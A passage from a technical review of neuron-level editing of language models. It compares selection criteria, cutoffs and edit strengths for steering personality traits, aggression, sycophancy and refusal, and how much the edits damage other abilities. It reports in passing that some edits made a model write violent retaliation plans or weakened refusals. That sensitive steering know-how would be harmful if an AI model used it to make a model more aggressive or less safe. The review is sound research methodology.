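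where ‖vᵢ‖ is the length of the output vector and ‖h‖ is the length of the block's whole output. Rescaling the weights no longer makes any difference. The absolute value also catches a kind of neuron that the mean difference, d and AUROC all miss: one that swings between +3 and −3 in trait samples and stays near zero in the others. Its average is about zero on both sides, but its average contribution is not. The price is that the measure drops the sign altogether, so a neuron that adds a vector on one side and subtracts it equally strongly on the other shows no difference. Nor is it quite a share of the output, because contributions can cancel. Two neurons that push in nearly opposite directions can each have a contribution greater than 1.

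The contribution's effect on the text depends on its length, the direction of vᵢ, and what later layers do with it. A vector that raises the score of "Ugh" affects the tone of a reply, while an equally long one may point in a direction that later layers barely use.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored features separately on what activates them and how they affect the output. They sampled 100 sparse-autoencoder features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models and listed the 20 tokens that each feature's output direction most favours. The input score measured how many of the tokens that most strongly activated the feature were on that list. The output score measured how much amplifying the feature raised the probability of the listed tokens after the neutral opening "In my experience,". Few features scored high on both. Early layers mostly had features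 with high input scores, and later layers had features with high output scores. One feature that responded to the word "primary" had almost no effect when amplified moderately, and made the model repeat "school" when amplified strongly.

When they discarded features with low output scores, results on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, improved two- to threefold. The size of the improvement may not carry over to neurons and personality traits, because the experiment used features and the benchmark covers steering towards concepts. The reason for the improvement should still apply, since a neuron's input weights and output vector are separate parameters, and a contrast between activations tests only what the neuron responds to. The effect needs testing even when a ranking by activation is consistent. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) ranked the rows of a model's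 weight matrices by average activation and got almost the same order from 8 texts as from 128, yet the lowest-ranked rows included many that the model could not do without.

The scores also don't measure a neuron's role in unrelated tasks. PersonalityBench has no arithmetic in it, so a neuron that perfectly separates extraverts from introverts would get the same d even if it were just as important for adding fractions. Neither of Zheng and colleagues' criteria tests whether a neuron is "involved in general language processing", though they write that their selection excludes such neurons. A high d shows that a neuron responds consistently to one contrast. Showing that it responds to little else would require recording it on other kinds of text.

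## Setting thresholds on effect size and magnitude

A score ranks neurons, and a cutoff determines how many to edit. NPTI uses a fixed cutoff, a difference of 10 percentage points in activation frequency, so the number of selected neurons varies by trait. DPN-LE combines a fixed cutoff on Cohen's d with a fixed share of neurons ranked by mean difference, and in practice the fixed share determines nearly all of the selection.

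### DPN-LE's rule

In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Zheng and colleagues keep neuron i if it meets two conditions:

- |dᵢ| is above 0.8 (the effect-size criterion).
- |sᵢ| is in the top 0.5% (the magnitude criterion).

Here dᵢ is Cohen's d and sᵢ is the mean difference. The surviving neurons with dᵢ above 0.8 form the high-trait set, and those with dᵢ below −0.8 form the low-trait set.

Merging the two sets would not change the edit, because DPN-LE applies the same formula to both. It adds a multiple of sᵢ to each neuron to strengthen a trait and subtracts it to weaken the trait. Adding sᵢ lowers the activations of neurons in the low-trait set, where sᵢ is always negative.

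Zheng and colleagues are less clear about whether the top 0.5% of neurons is taken across all layers or within each layer. They call the cutoff "global" when they define it, but elsewhere they give it as a share of each layer. Both readings produce an average of about 72 neurons per layer, because 0.5% of 14,336 is 71.7, but a single cutoff for all layers would select more neurons from layers with larger activations. The per-layer reading better fits their remark that a layer typically contains about 70 selected neurons.

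### What each criterion removes

The effect-size criterion alone would select a very large set of neurons. In layer 12, the first layer that DPN-LE edits in Llama, 5,799 neurons (40% of the layer) have a |d| above 0.8 for openness. Agreeableness has the fewest, at 3,067 (21%), and the average over the five traits is 4,135. Raising the cutoff to 1.0 would still keep 4,363 neurons for openness. If the other 19 edited layers are similar, a cutoff of 0.8 alone would select roughly 83,000 neurons per trait.

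The magnitude criterion alone would keep 72 neurons per layer, and the full rule keeps 71 or 72, depending on the trait. Over all 20 layers, the final sets contain between 1,407 neurons (agreeableness) and 1,433 (extraversion), compared with 1,440 for magnitude alone. The effect-size criterion therefore removes only 0.5% to 2.3% of the neurons that pass the magnitude criterion. Zheng and colleagues report 1% to 4% for the trait that loses the most neurons this way in each of their two models. The edit would be almost the same without the effect-size criterion, but the set would be nearly 60 times larger without the magnitude criterion.

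This overlap isn't inevitable. The mean difference equals d times the neuron's standard deviation, so a neuron with a small d can still reach the top 0.5% if its activation varies enough. If the two criteria were unrelated, about 71% of the top neurons in layer 12 would fail the effect-size test. Almost none do, so neurons whose large mean difference comes from a few extreme samples must be rare in these data.

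The effect-size criterion could still be a useful safeguard when the contrast is poor. A top-0.5% rule always returns the same number of neurons, even with shuffled high-trait and low-trait labels. Hardly any neuron would reach a |d| of 0.8 with shuffled labels, so adding the effect-size criterion would leave an almost empty set. This could matter for a model such as Mistral-7B-Instruct, which barely changed its conscientiousness when prompted to.

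Liang and colleagues use the same two scores to find safety neurons, but they keep a neuron if it passes either their cutoff on the mean difference or a Cohen's d of 1.0. This gives the looser test more influence. A d of 1.0 can admit a large part of a layer, as it does for openness in Llama, so the effect-size test may supply most of the set. They added Cohen's d to guard against extreme samples, but a neuron whose mean difference is inflated by such samples still passes, whatever its d. Requiring both conditions, as DPN-LE does, would exclude that neuron if its d was low.

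### The lower cutoff for Qwen

Zheng and colleagues lower the effect-size cutoff to 0.3 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct because, they say, the differences between high-trait and low-trait activations are generally weaker in this model and a cutoff of 0.8 would leave too few neurons. But by their own counts, an average of 40% of neurons in Qwen's first edited layer (layer 14) have a |d| above 0.8, compared with 29% in Llama's (layer 12). Even for neuroticism, the worst case, a cutoff of 0.8 would remove no more than 4% of the top neurons in Qwen's layer 14.

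Later layers may explain the choice of cutoff. The top 0.5% of a Qwen layer is 95 neurons, but for neuroticism the full rule keeps an average of only 88, about 7% fewer, even with the cutoff at 0.3. Some later layers must therefore contain more neurons with a large mean difference and a very small d than layer 14 does. A cutoff of 0.8 would presumably remove more neurons, though the published counts don't show how many.

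The lower cutoff is also more likely to admit neurons that respond only to the persona description. For such a neuron, 0.3 is less than two standard errors from zero, and about 6% of them would pass by chance.

### Comparing the criteria by what the edits do

Zheng and colleagues vary the edit strength and the share of neurons, but they don't compare how the model behaves when neurons are selected by effect size alone with how it behaves when they are selected by magnitude alone. They argue that effect size alone may select too many neurons. The cutoff of 0.8 would cause this, rather than the score itself, since one could instead take the 72 neurons with the highest |d| in each layer.

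A fair test would use sets of equal size in the same layers: the top 72 neurons per layer by |s|, the top 72 by |d|, and 72 chosen at random. Some neurons with a high |d|, like neuron A in the earlier example, may have a tiny mean difference, so each set would need its own strength γ. The experimenters could raise γ for each set until the model reached the same trait score on new questions, then compare fluency, arithmetic and factual recall. If consistent neurons are also less involved in other tasks, editing the set chosen by |d| should do less damage.

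A second comparison would show whether d matters among neurons with a large mean difference. One could take the top 3% of neurons in each layer by magnitude and edit the one-sixth with the highest |d|, then separately edit the one-sixth with the lowest. Each set would contain about 72 neurons per layer. Their average mean differences might not match, so this test would also need adjusted strengths.

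*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) describes an experiment that switched off 28 neurons, about 0.006% of the model, chosen in three ways. Switching off the neurons whose impact scores differed most between random inputs and questions from HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark, cut performance by 17.8%. Switching off the 28 neurons with the highest average impact, or 28 random ones, had a negligible effect. All three sets were the same size, so the difference must come from which neurons were switched off.

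High average activation may matter more when the set is larger. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) selected neurons by average activation, without comparing tasks. Setting the top 1% to zero reduced medical performance by 20%, and setting the top 5% to zero reduced it by 62.6%. The paper concludes that a small subset of neurons carries important medical information, but losing the most active neurons could damage almost any task. DPN-LE's magnitude criterion may have a similar weakness, because neurons with large mean differences may tend to have large activations in general and may be needed for much more than personality.

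Dong, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons*, tested a pair of criteria closer to DPN-LE's. To improve the mathematical reasoning of Qwen3-1.7B, they compared its neurons' activations during correct and incorrect solutions. They kept only neurons whose average activation was positive in one group and negative in the other, then took the 50 with the largest differences between the two averages. Neuron C in the earlier example, which moves from 2.0 to 2.9, would fail the first criterion despite its large and consistent shift.

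On 45 competition problems from 2024 and 2025, the model solved 20 unedited and 26 with the full method. Without the sign filter, the edited model solved 22. It solved 21 when neurons were ranked by a trained classifier's weights instead of the mean difference, and 14 when random neurons were edited. The result for random neurons shows that editing very few neurons can do harm. The model solved only four fewer problems without the sign filter than with it, which is too small a difference to establish that the filter helps.

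### How many neurons an edit changes

Zheng and colleagues count an average of 711 neurons in DPN-LE's high-trait sets and 713 in its low-trait sets. For NPTI, they count 21,223 and 22,140. The figure of 20,000 neurons per trait that Deng and colleagues report seems to be the size of one NPTI set rather than both together.

Strengthening or weakening a trait uses both the high-trait and low-trait sets, so an edit involves about 1,424 neurons for DPN-LE and 43,363 for NPTI. To strengthen a trait, NPTI raises the values of neurons in the high-trait set and sets any positive values in the low-trait set to zero. It does not change low-trait neurons whose values are already negative, so it changes fewer than 43,363 neurons on a typical token. DPN-LE's formula does not skip neurons with negative values.

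DPN-LE's "0.5% of neurons" is a share of the neurons in the 20 layers it edits, or 0.31% of all neurons in the model. NPTI edits about 9.5% in total. In Qwen, DPN-LE edits around 1,290 neurons in 14 layers, or 0.24% of the model's neurons.

The table shows how the two kinds of cutoff affect the total for each trait. The middle column gives the number of layer 12 neurons that pass DPN-LE's effect-size criterion.

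| Trait | NPTI, both sets | d beyond ±0.8, layer 12 only | DPN-LE, both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 59,983 | 5,799 | 1,429 |
| Extraversion | 51,946 | 4,124 | 1,433 |
| Agreeableness | 42,091 | 3,067 | 1,407 |
| Neuroticism | 35,524 | 4,186 | 1,429 |
| Conscientiousness | 27,275 | 3,499 | 1,422 |

NPTI's fixed threshold selects more than twice as many neurons for openness as for conscientiousness. Openness also has the most neurons with a large d, so its two poles seem to differ more inside the model, either because of the trait itself or because of how the descriptions are worded. DPN-LE selects a fixed share of neurons, so every trait gets a set of nearly the same size and this difference doesn't show in the set sizes. That makes the traits easier to compare, but the best size for one trait may be wrong for another.

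### Selecting a larger or smaller share

Zheng and colleagues tested five shares, from 0.1% to 3% of each layer, with the strength fixed at 1.0 and the effect-size cutoff at 0.8. Each cell below gives the trait score followed by the fluency score, both out of 10.

| Share | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7.27 / 9.71 | 7.06 / 9.99 | 7.80 / 9.91 | 6.82 / 9.97 | 8.81 / 9.91 | 7.55 / 9.90 |
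| 0.5% | 8.49 / 8.22 | 8.15 / 9.73 | 8.39 / 9.20 | 8.28 / 9.76 | 9.62 / 9.75 | 8.59 / 9.33 |
| 1% | 9.12 / 7.03 | 8.45 / 8.96 | 7.09 / 7.03 | 8.62 / 9.74 | 9.72 / 9.56 | 8.60 / 8.46 |
| 2% | 8.87 / 7.14 | 8.46 / 9.21 | 7.20 / 5.64 | 8.90 / 9.51 | 9.72 / 9.17 | 8.63 / 8.13 |
| 3% | 8.87 / 6.77 | 8.62 / 9.11 | 7.22 / 5.16 | 9.00 / 9.42 | 9.70 / 8.45 | 8.68 / 7.78 |

On average, going from 0.1% to 0.5% raises the trait score by about a point and lowers fluency by half a point. Beyond 0.5%, the average trait score barely moves while fluency keeps falling. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a small set of highly specific neurons works better than a larger, less specific one.

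The flat average is misleading, because extraversion behaves differently from the other traits. Between 0.5% and 1%, its trait score drops by 1.30 points, while the other four rise by an average of 0.34. Extraversion also accounts for about half of the total loss of fluency between 0.5% and 3%. The extraversion text may have become too broken for the judge to recognise an extravert or an introvert in it. For agreeableness, going from 0.5% to 3% raises the trait score by 0.72 and lowers fluency by only 0.34, a trade-off many users would accept.

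Fixing the strength also puts the larger sets at a disadvantage. Editing more neurons by the same rule usually adds a longer vector to the residual stream, so each step up in the table makes the edit bigger as well as broader. A few runs from the same paper, with 0.5% of neurons at strength 1.2, allow a rough comparison:

- For conscientiousness, 0.5% at strength 1.2 scored 8.61 for the trait and 9.00 for fluency. This is almost the same as 3% at strength 1.0 (8.62 and 9.11), which edits up to six times as many neurons.
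- For openness, 0.5% at strength 1.2 scored 8.97 and 5.56, and 1% at strength 1.0 did better on both counts (9.12 and 7.03).
- For extraversion, 0.5% at strength 1.2 scored 8.07 and 7.61, and 1% at strength 1.0 did worse on both (7.09 and 7.03).

With about 90 test questions per trait, a difference of a tenth of a point could be noise, but the gaps for openness and extraversion are much larger. Moving more neurons a shorter distance seems to be better than moving fewer neurons further for some traits and worse for others. The experiment measured only fluency, so it doesn't show whether arithmetic or factual recall would follow the same pattern.

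Deng and colleagues ran a similar test of NPTI at strength 1.4, changing the required difference in activation frequency. As they lowered it and selected more neurons, the trait score rose and fluency fell. They chose 10 points because fluency levelled off there while the trait score was still fairly high. Their formula also softens the cutoff by adjusting neurons with smaller differences less. A neuron in the set being raised gets a weight of 0.38 if its difference is 10 points and 0.82 if it is 30.

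Adding neurons tends to reduce fluency within each method, but this pattern doesn't hold between methods. NPTI edits about 43,000 neurons and averages 9.43 for the trait and 9.86 for fluency in Deng and colleagues' tests. DPN-LE at 3% edits at most 8,600 and averages 8.68 for the trait and 7.78 for fluency. The two papers graded their responses separately, which could account for a small gap but probably not for two points of fluency. The number of neurons edited therefore can't be the only thing that affects fluency.

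### Varying the share of aggression neurons

In their study of aggression, Lee and colleagues edited much larger shares of neurons, between 1% and 10%, starting with those whose activity was most concentrated in either aggressive or peaceful text. In Llama-3.1-8B, 1% of all neurons is three times as many as DPN-LE edits, and 10% is slightly more than NPTI's total. They either set the selected neurons' activations to zero or replaced them with each neuron's average on aggressive text. They edited either all the layers or only the bottom, middle or top ones. The edited models answered 75 provocative questions, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer was aggressive or harmful.

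| Model | Aggressive answers, unedited | Highest share after an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 19% |
| Mistral-7B | 5% | 15% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1% | 5% |

The highest figures are larger than the typical effect because each is the maximum over as many as 80 combinations of share, layers and type of edit. For Llama, the rise from 8% to 19% is about eight more aggressive answers, and the average over all edits to the whole of Llama was 7%, slightly below the unedited model. Qwen's increase of about 25 answers is much harder to attribute to chance.

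In most of the models, aggression peaked when somewhere between 1% and 10% of neurons were edited, then levelled off or fell as more were edited. This is partly because Lee and colleagues told the judge to count an ungrammatical or illogical answer as acceptable if it wasn't aggressive, so a model that had stopped producing sentences would look safe. When they set 5% of Qwen's neurons to their average values on aggressive text, the model wrote an organised plan for retaliation. At 10% it produced only repeated punctuation and line breaks, and the measured aggression fell. Zheng and colleagues scored fluency separately, which makes the same kind of breakdown visible for extraversion.

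The type of edit mattered as well as the share of neurons edited. In Lee and colleagues' sample answers, raising 10% of the neurons to their averages destroyed Qwen's output, but after 10% were set to zero, it still wrote coherent, violent text. Oddly, zeroing "aggression neurons" made the model more aggressive, possibly because the selection also included neurons active mainly in peaceful text. Those neurons may have helped the model stay polite or refuse.

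### Very small sets

Other experiments suggest that a few units can produce much of an effect, at least in some models. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) tried to make models decline to answer ambiguous questions. Steering three units in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct made the model abstain on 52.0% of questions, compared with 58.2% for 100 units. In Gemma-7B, on a different dataset, steering one unit made the model abstain on only 11.6%, compared with 56.8% for every dimension. These units appear to be coordinates of the model's hidden state rather than MLP neurons. Editing one adds directly to the residual stream along a single axis, so these results can't be used to recommend how many MLP neurons to edit.

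Dong and colleagues varied the number of MLP neurons they edited. Accuracy on the 2024 competition problems rose up to about 50 neurons, or 0.03% of the model, and then declined. At 2,000 neurons, or 1.2%, it was around six percentage points lower than at 50. The test had only 23 problems, so six points is one or two answers, and the best number could easily be higher or lower than 50.

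## Changing the selected neurons and setting the strength

The edit rule determines how much each selected neuron changes and whether that change depends on the token. Two methods can therefore edit the same neurons and do very different amounts of damage.

### What each edit does to a neuron

Suppose a neuron's activation is 3.0 on one token, 0.1 on the next and −1.0 on a third. Five common edits would change these values as follows.

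| Edit | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 0.1 | −1.0 |
| Set to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cap at zero | 0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Multiply by 2 | 6.0 | 0.2 | −2.0 |
| Add 1 | 4.0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Impose a floor of 1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Multiplying a neuron's activation by a factor changes it in proportion to its current value, so this does almost nothing on tokens where the activation is close to zero. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) uses a factor of zero to switch a neuron off, a factor between 0 and 1 to weaken it, and a factor above 1 to amplify it. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) also allows negative factors, which reverse the neuron's effect, and applies the factor to the output vector in the stored weights. Most methods use one factor for all the selected neurons, though *CANS* (2026) chooses a separate one for each. Finding a good factor usually takes trial and error,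 as *Locate, Steer, and Improve* notes.

Adding a fixed amount to a neuron's activation changes it equally on every token, whatever the text is about. *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026) does this to a single MLP neuron, throughout the prompt and the answer, to shift a model's investment preferences. An edit can also cover only some of the tokens. When *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) measures the probability of an existing text, it multiplies the selected neurons' activations only on the part that shows the behaviour. During generation, it multiplies them on every new token.

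In a gated block, the effect of adding a constant also depends on whether it is added to the activation or the gate value. Adding 1 to the gate value changes the activation by x·uᵢ, which varies from token to token and can be negative. Multiplying either one has the same effect, since doubling the gate value doubles the activation.

In *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues (2026) compared four of these edits on the gate values of the same neurons. They asked Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that can speak, to repeat neutral sentences in a happy, angry, sad or surprised voice, and edited the 0.5% of neurons most specific to each emotion. Only multiplication consistently strengthened the intended emotion. Adding a constant or setting a minimum value strengthened sadness but did not reliably strengthen the other emotions, and setting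 the neurons to zero weakened the intended emotion.

Zhao and colleagues added the same constant to every neuron, but a shift that is large for one neuron may be trivial for another. Their result therefore doesn't show that addition is a poor method in general. NPTI and DPN-LE both scale the added amount to each neuron.

Damage also grew quickly with strength in this experiment. The word error rate was 19.0% without an edit. Multiplying the selected gate values by 1.5 raised it to 20.7%, by 2 to 29.7%, and by 3 to 203.7%. (The rate can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors.) Over the same range of multipliers, the gain in correctly recognised emotions rose only from 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points, according to one of the two automatic judges. Doubling the gate values of an equal number of random neurons gave an error rate of 22.5%, so the choice of neurons mattered too. However, the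 selected neurons may have had larger gate values than the random ones, in which case doubling also changed them more.

### NPTI's rule

NPTI edits gate values. Writing nᵢ for a neuron's gate value, Deng and colleagues strengthen a trait with two operations:

- For neurons in the high-trait set, nᵢ becomes nᵢ + γ × a₉₅ × f(δᵢ).
- For neurons in the low-trait set, nᵢ becomes min(0, nᵢ).

To weaken the trait, they swap the two sets. Here a₉₅ is the 95th percentile of the neuron's own values before the edit, and δᵢ is its difference in activation frequency. The weighting function is

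f(δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−10(|δ| − 0.15)))

At the strength that Deng and colleagues use for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, γ = 1.4, the amounts are:

| Difference in activation frequency | f(δ) | Amount added to the gate value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.38 | 0.53 × a₉₅ |
| 15 points | 0.50 | 0.70 × a₉₅ |
| 30 points | 0.82 | 1.14 × a₉₅ |
| 50 points | 0.97 | 1.36 × a₉₅ |

The edit therefore adds about half of a neuron's 95th-percentile value on every token if the neuron barely passed the 10-point cutoff. If that percentile is 2.0, the edit adds 1.06. SiLU never goes below about −0.28, so the gate value is now at least 0.78 on every token. A neuron that was active on, say, 60% of tokens in extraverted answers is now active on every token, including those in arithmetic problems.

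NPTI raises the neuron's gate value, which changes its activation by 1.06 × x·uᵢ. The sign of this change depends on the context, so the edit does not push the neuron's output vector in a consistent direction. The activation rises by 1.59 where x·uᵢ is 1.5 and falls by 1.59 where x·uᵢ is −1.5.

Capping has the opposite effect on the other set of neurons. It leaves only small negative gate values, which almost switches each neuron off. Deng and colleagues took the idea from earlier work on multilingual models, which found that deactivating the neurons tied to one language made the models worse at that language and had little effect on others.

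The capping rule does not include the strength γ. Even at γ = 0, NPTI would cap an average of more than 21,000 neurons, so lowering the strength can't remove all the damage. A run at γ = 0 would show how much of the damage comes from capping alone.

As Deng and colleagues raised γ, the trait score rose and fluency fell. They chose the value with the highest trait score among those that kept fluency at about the level of a prompted model. Removing f left the trait scores nearly unchanged but made the text considerably less fluent for most traits.

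Their explanation is that neurons with a small δ are less related to the trait and more important for other things. A simpler possibility is that fluency falls because the edit as a whole is much larger without f, when a neuron at the 10-point cutoff receives 1.4 × a₉₅ instead of 0.53 × a₉₅. Lowering γ in the unweighted version until the trait scores matched would separate the two explanations. In either case, the same neurons were selected with and without f, so the loss of fluency must come from how far the edit moved them.

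### DPN-LE's rule

DPN-LE edits the activation itself:

aᵢ becomes aᵢ + γ × sᵢ

Zheng and colleagues subtract γ × sᵢ to weaken the trait. Since sᵢ is the mean difference, adding γ × sᵢ with γ = 1 would move a neuron from its low-trait average to its high-trait average.

In an unedited model, a neuron's activation is usually between its low-trait and high-trait averages. Neuron C in the earlier example averages 2.0 on the low-trait side and 2.9 on the high-trait side, with a standard deviation of 0.6. If its usual activation is 2.45, halfway between these averages, a strength of 0.5 raises it to the high-trait average. A strength of 1.5 raises it to 3.80, which is 1.5 standard deviations above that average.

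Editing many layers may cause a further overshoot. Some of the mean difference in layer 25 exists because layers 12 to 24 have already changed the residual stream. When DPN-LE edits those earlier layers, neurons in layer 25 should shift part of the way before they are edited, and the rule then adds the full mean difference on top.

DPN-LE adds the same amount on every token, so in each layer it acts as a steering vector built from a small set of neurons. NPTI's edit varies with the token, so it can't be written as a fixed steering vector.

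A second version, DPN-LE_w, gives each neuron a weight wᵢ between 0.75 and 1.0:

aᵢ becomes aᵢ + γ × sᵢ × wᵢ

Neurons with a higher |d| get a higher weight, but the weights vary less than in NPTI, where a neuron with a 50-point difference gets about 2.6 times the weight of one at the cutoff.

### What happens as the strength rises

Zheng and colleagues ran both versions at five strengths, always with the top 0.5% of neurons and an effect-size cutoff of 0.8. Each cell gives the average trait score, then the average fluency score.

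| Strength γ | DPN-LE | DPN-LE_w |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.32 / 9.98 | 7.12 / 10.00 |
| 0.8 | 8.02 / 9.85 | 7.84 / 9.89 |
| 1.0 | 8.59 / 9.33 | 8.33 / 9.63 |
| 1.2 | 8.85 / 8.17 | 8.68 / 8.84 |
| 1.5 | 8.49 / 5.42 | 8.66 / 6.58 |

The same neurons are edited at every strength, so the drop in fluency comes entirely from changing them more. Fluency also drops faster as the strength increases. Raising the strength from 0.8 to 1.0 adds 0.57 to the trait score and lowers fluency by 0.52. Raising it from 1.0 to 1.2 adds only 0.26 and lowers fluency by 1.16, and the last increase after that lowers both scores. Zheng and colleagues recommend a strength between 0.8 and 1.0.

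The trait score falls at a strength of 1.5 because the judge can only detect a personality in readable text. Each trait score is the sum of two marks from 1 to 5, one for each pole, so text that shows neither pole should score about 6. Extraversion comes close to this at 1.5, with a trait score of 6.20 and a fluency score of 2.67 (the minimum is 2). Openness drops from 8.97 at 1.2 to 7.82 at 1.5, where its fluency score is 3.52.

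Other traits do much better at the same strength. Agreeableness reaches its highest trait score, 9.51, at a strength of 1.5, and its fluency is still 8.74. Neuroticism scores 9.71 despite a fluency of only 5.35, perhaps because disjointed text can still sound anxious. A single strength is therefore too high for some traits and too low for others.

Zheng and colleagues say the weighting makes the edit more stable, because DPN-LE_w is more fluent than DPN-LE at strength 1.5. But the weights also make the edit smaller. If they are spread evenly between 0.75 and 1.0, they average 0.875, so DPN-LE_w at 1.2 moves the neurons about as far as DPN-LE at 1.05. Interpolating between the DPN-LE results at 1.0 and 1.2 gives about 8.66 for the trait and 9.04 for fluency at 1.05. DPN-LE_w scored 8.68 and 8.84 at 1.2. The matches at other strengths are similarly close, except that at 1.5 DPN-LE_w is somewhat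 less fluent than the interpolated value. Most of the apparent benefit could therefore come from the smaller edit.

DPN-LE's main trait score is 9.11, higher than the average at any single strength in the sweep. Zheng and colleagues list a separate best strength for each trait and direction, from 0.8 to 1.5, and the main score probably comes from these settings. They tested arithmetic and factual recall at 0.8, where the average trait score in the sweep is 8.02. A user who wanted the stronger personality would have to accept more damage than those tests measured.

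### Training only the selected neurons

Fine-tuning lets the training process decide how far to move each weight. *A Few Bad Neurons* applies it to sycophancy in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The method has four steps:

1. A pretrained sparse autoencoder converts the MLP activations in each layer into features.
2. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier, learns to predict from these features whether a response is sycophantic.
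3. The autoencoder's decoder converts the probe's weights back into scores for the model's own units. The researchers keep the highest-scoring units that together account for 20% of the total, about 3% of all units in the chosen layers.
4. During fine-tuning, a mask sets the gradients of all other weights to zero, so only weights attached to the selected units change.

The dataset has 20,000 prompts, about 1,200 of which were used to train the probe. Each fine-tuning example pairs a prompt that invites sycophancy with a response that isn't sycophantic. The loss includes a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model's outputs to discourage unrelated changes.

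The selected units are probably coordinates of the residual stream, although the paper calls them MLP neurons. The decoded scores have the same shape as the input to the MLP block, not the longer vector inside it. The training rule unfreezes column i of the two input matrices and row i of the output matrix. In the usual software layout, these are the weights through which every MLP neuron in the layer reads from and writes to one residual-stream coordinate. If the units are residual-stream coordinates, the training slightly changes all the neurons in a layer, and the 3% isn't comparable with the shares that NPTI and DPN-LE edit.

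The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model preferred the sycophantic answer to a neutral one. The three question sets cover natural language processing (NLP), politics and philosophy.

| Method | 2B: NLP | 2B: politics | 2B: philosophy | 9B: NLP | 9B: politics | 9B: philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 91 | 50 | 90 | 99 | 74 | 99 |
| Synthetic data | 49 | 49 | 80 | 99 | 75 | 99 |
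| 48 attention heads | 90 | 50 | 90 | 99 | 74 | 99 |
| Units chosen by a plain probe | 50 | 86 | 54 | 80 | 92 | 70 |
| Units chosen with the autoencoder | 50 | 80 | 50 | 83 | 86 | 61 |

The first baseline fine-tunes the model on generated questions that separate facts from the user's opinion. The second trains only the attention heads most involved in sycophancy. Neither changed the 9B model much. The new method reduced sycophancy on NLP and philosophy in both models but increased it on politics, by 29 and 12 percentage points, although the paper lists politics among the improvements.

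Training may have removed the smaller model's preference without teaching it to resist flattery. Each question has two options, so a model that chose at random would also score 50%. On Syco-Bench, a set of four further tests, both models copied the user's position less but accepted delusional claims slightly more often.

Choosing units with a plain probe on the raw activations worked about as well as choosing them with the autoencoder. The paper doesn't compare the selected units with randomly chosen ones, or with training all the weights on the same data and loss, so it doesn't show that the selection helped. It also doesn't test arithmetic, recall or other unrelated abilities. The researchers warn that training so few neurons can easily go too far and cause catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses things it had already learned.

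### Turning a steering vector into weight edits

*Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) edits the weights of individual attention heads and MLP neurons without training. It bases the edits on a steering vector for each block, which is the average difference in the block's output between responses that show a behaviour and responses that don't.

For an MLP neuron, their formula reduces to a simple change in the output vector:

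vᵢ becomes vᵢ ± λᵢt

Here t is the steering vector scaled to length 1. The sign is plus if the neuron's average activation is positive and minus if it is negative, so the change pushes the residual stream towards t on average. The neuron's activation stays the same unless earlier edits have altered its input, but the vector it writes to the residual stream changes slightly. The edit has no effect on tokens where the neuron's activation is zero.

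The size of the change depends on cᵢ, the cosine between the neuron's output vector and t:

λᵢ = max(|cᵢ| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

A neuron with |cᵢ| below ρα is not edited, and above that threshold the edit grows steadily with |cᵢ|. With ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.8, the threshold is 0.40, so a neuron with a cosine of 0.45 gets λ = 0.5 and one with a cosine of 0.35 is not edited. With ρ = 0.7 and α = 0.1, the threshold is only 0.07, and the neuron with a cosine of 0.35 gets λ = 0.44. Sun and colleagues searched for the best values of ρ and α for each model and behaviour. The first pair of values is in the range they chose for making Llama-2-7B-Chat refuse harmful requests, and the second is in the range for shortening the reasoning of Qwen3-4B-Thinking.

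The best edits for refusal and truthfulness were mostly to a few attention heads. Refusals by Llama-2-7B-Chat under attack rose from 49.9% to 88.2%, while average accuracy on mathematics, programming and commonsense questions fell from 35.5% to 28.0%. Shorter reasoning depended on many small edits to MLP neurons across the layers. Editing only MLP neurons cut Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average solution length on the MATH-500 benchmark from 6,675 tokens to 4,045. Personality was not tested, so it is unclear which pattern it would follow.

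Sun and colleagues also replaced the gradual formula for distributing strength with a hard cutoff that kept the same number of components. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score across six models fell from 0.79 to 0.61 for the target behaviour and from 0.54 to 0.45 for other abilities. How far each component moves therefore matters even when the number of components is fixed.

Setting α to zero produces a dense edit, which changes every component at least slightly. This had very different effects on two models edited for truthfulness. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0% on all three ability benchmarks, compared with an average of 62.7% for the sparse edit. Gemma-2-2B scored 45.1%, slightly above the 44.4% for its sparse edit. The dense edit changes more components and is also larger overall, so either difference could have caused Llama's drop.

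## Measuring damage to unrelated abilities

Zheng and colleagues found that NPTI lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on GSM8K by an average of 28 percentage points, while Deng and colleagues, who developed NPTI, found a loss of about 2 points. Much of the argument for editing fewer neurons depends on the larger figure.

### NPTI and DPN-LE on the same benchmarks

Zheng and colleagues raised and lowered each of the Big Five traits, giving ten edits per method. They tested every edited model on the 1,319 GSM8K test questions and on the first 1,000 validation questions of both HotpotQA and TriviaQA. They ran NPTI at a strength of 1.4 and both versions of DPN-LE at 0.8. Each cell below gives the average change in percentage points, first for the five high-trait edits and then for the five low-trait edits.

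| Benchmark | Unedited score | NPTI | DPN-LE | DPN-LE_w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, accuracy | 75.4 | −16.0 / −40.8 | −10.3 / −5.1 | −7.1 / −5.9 |
| HotpotQA, exact match | 13.0 | +0.5 / −1.5 | −1.6 / −1.4 | −1.0 / −1.0 |
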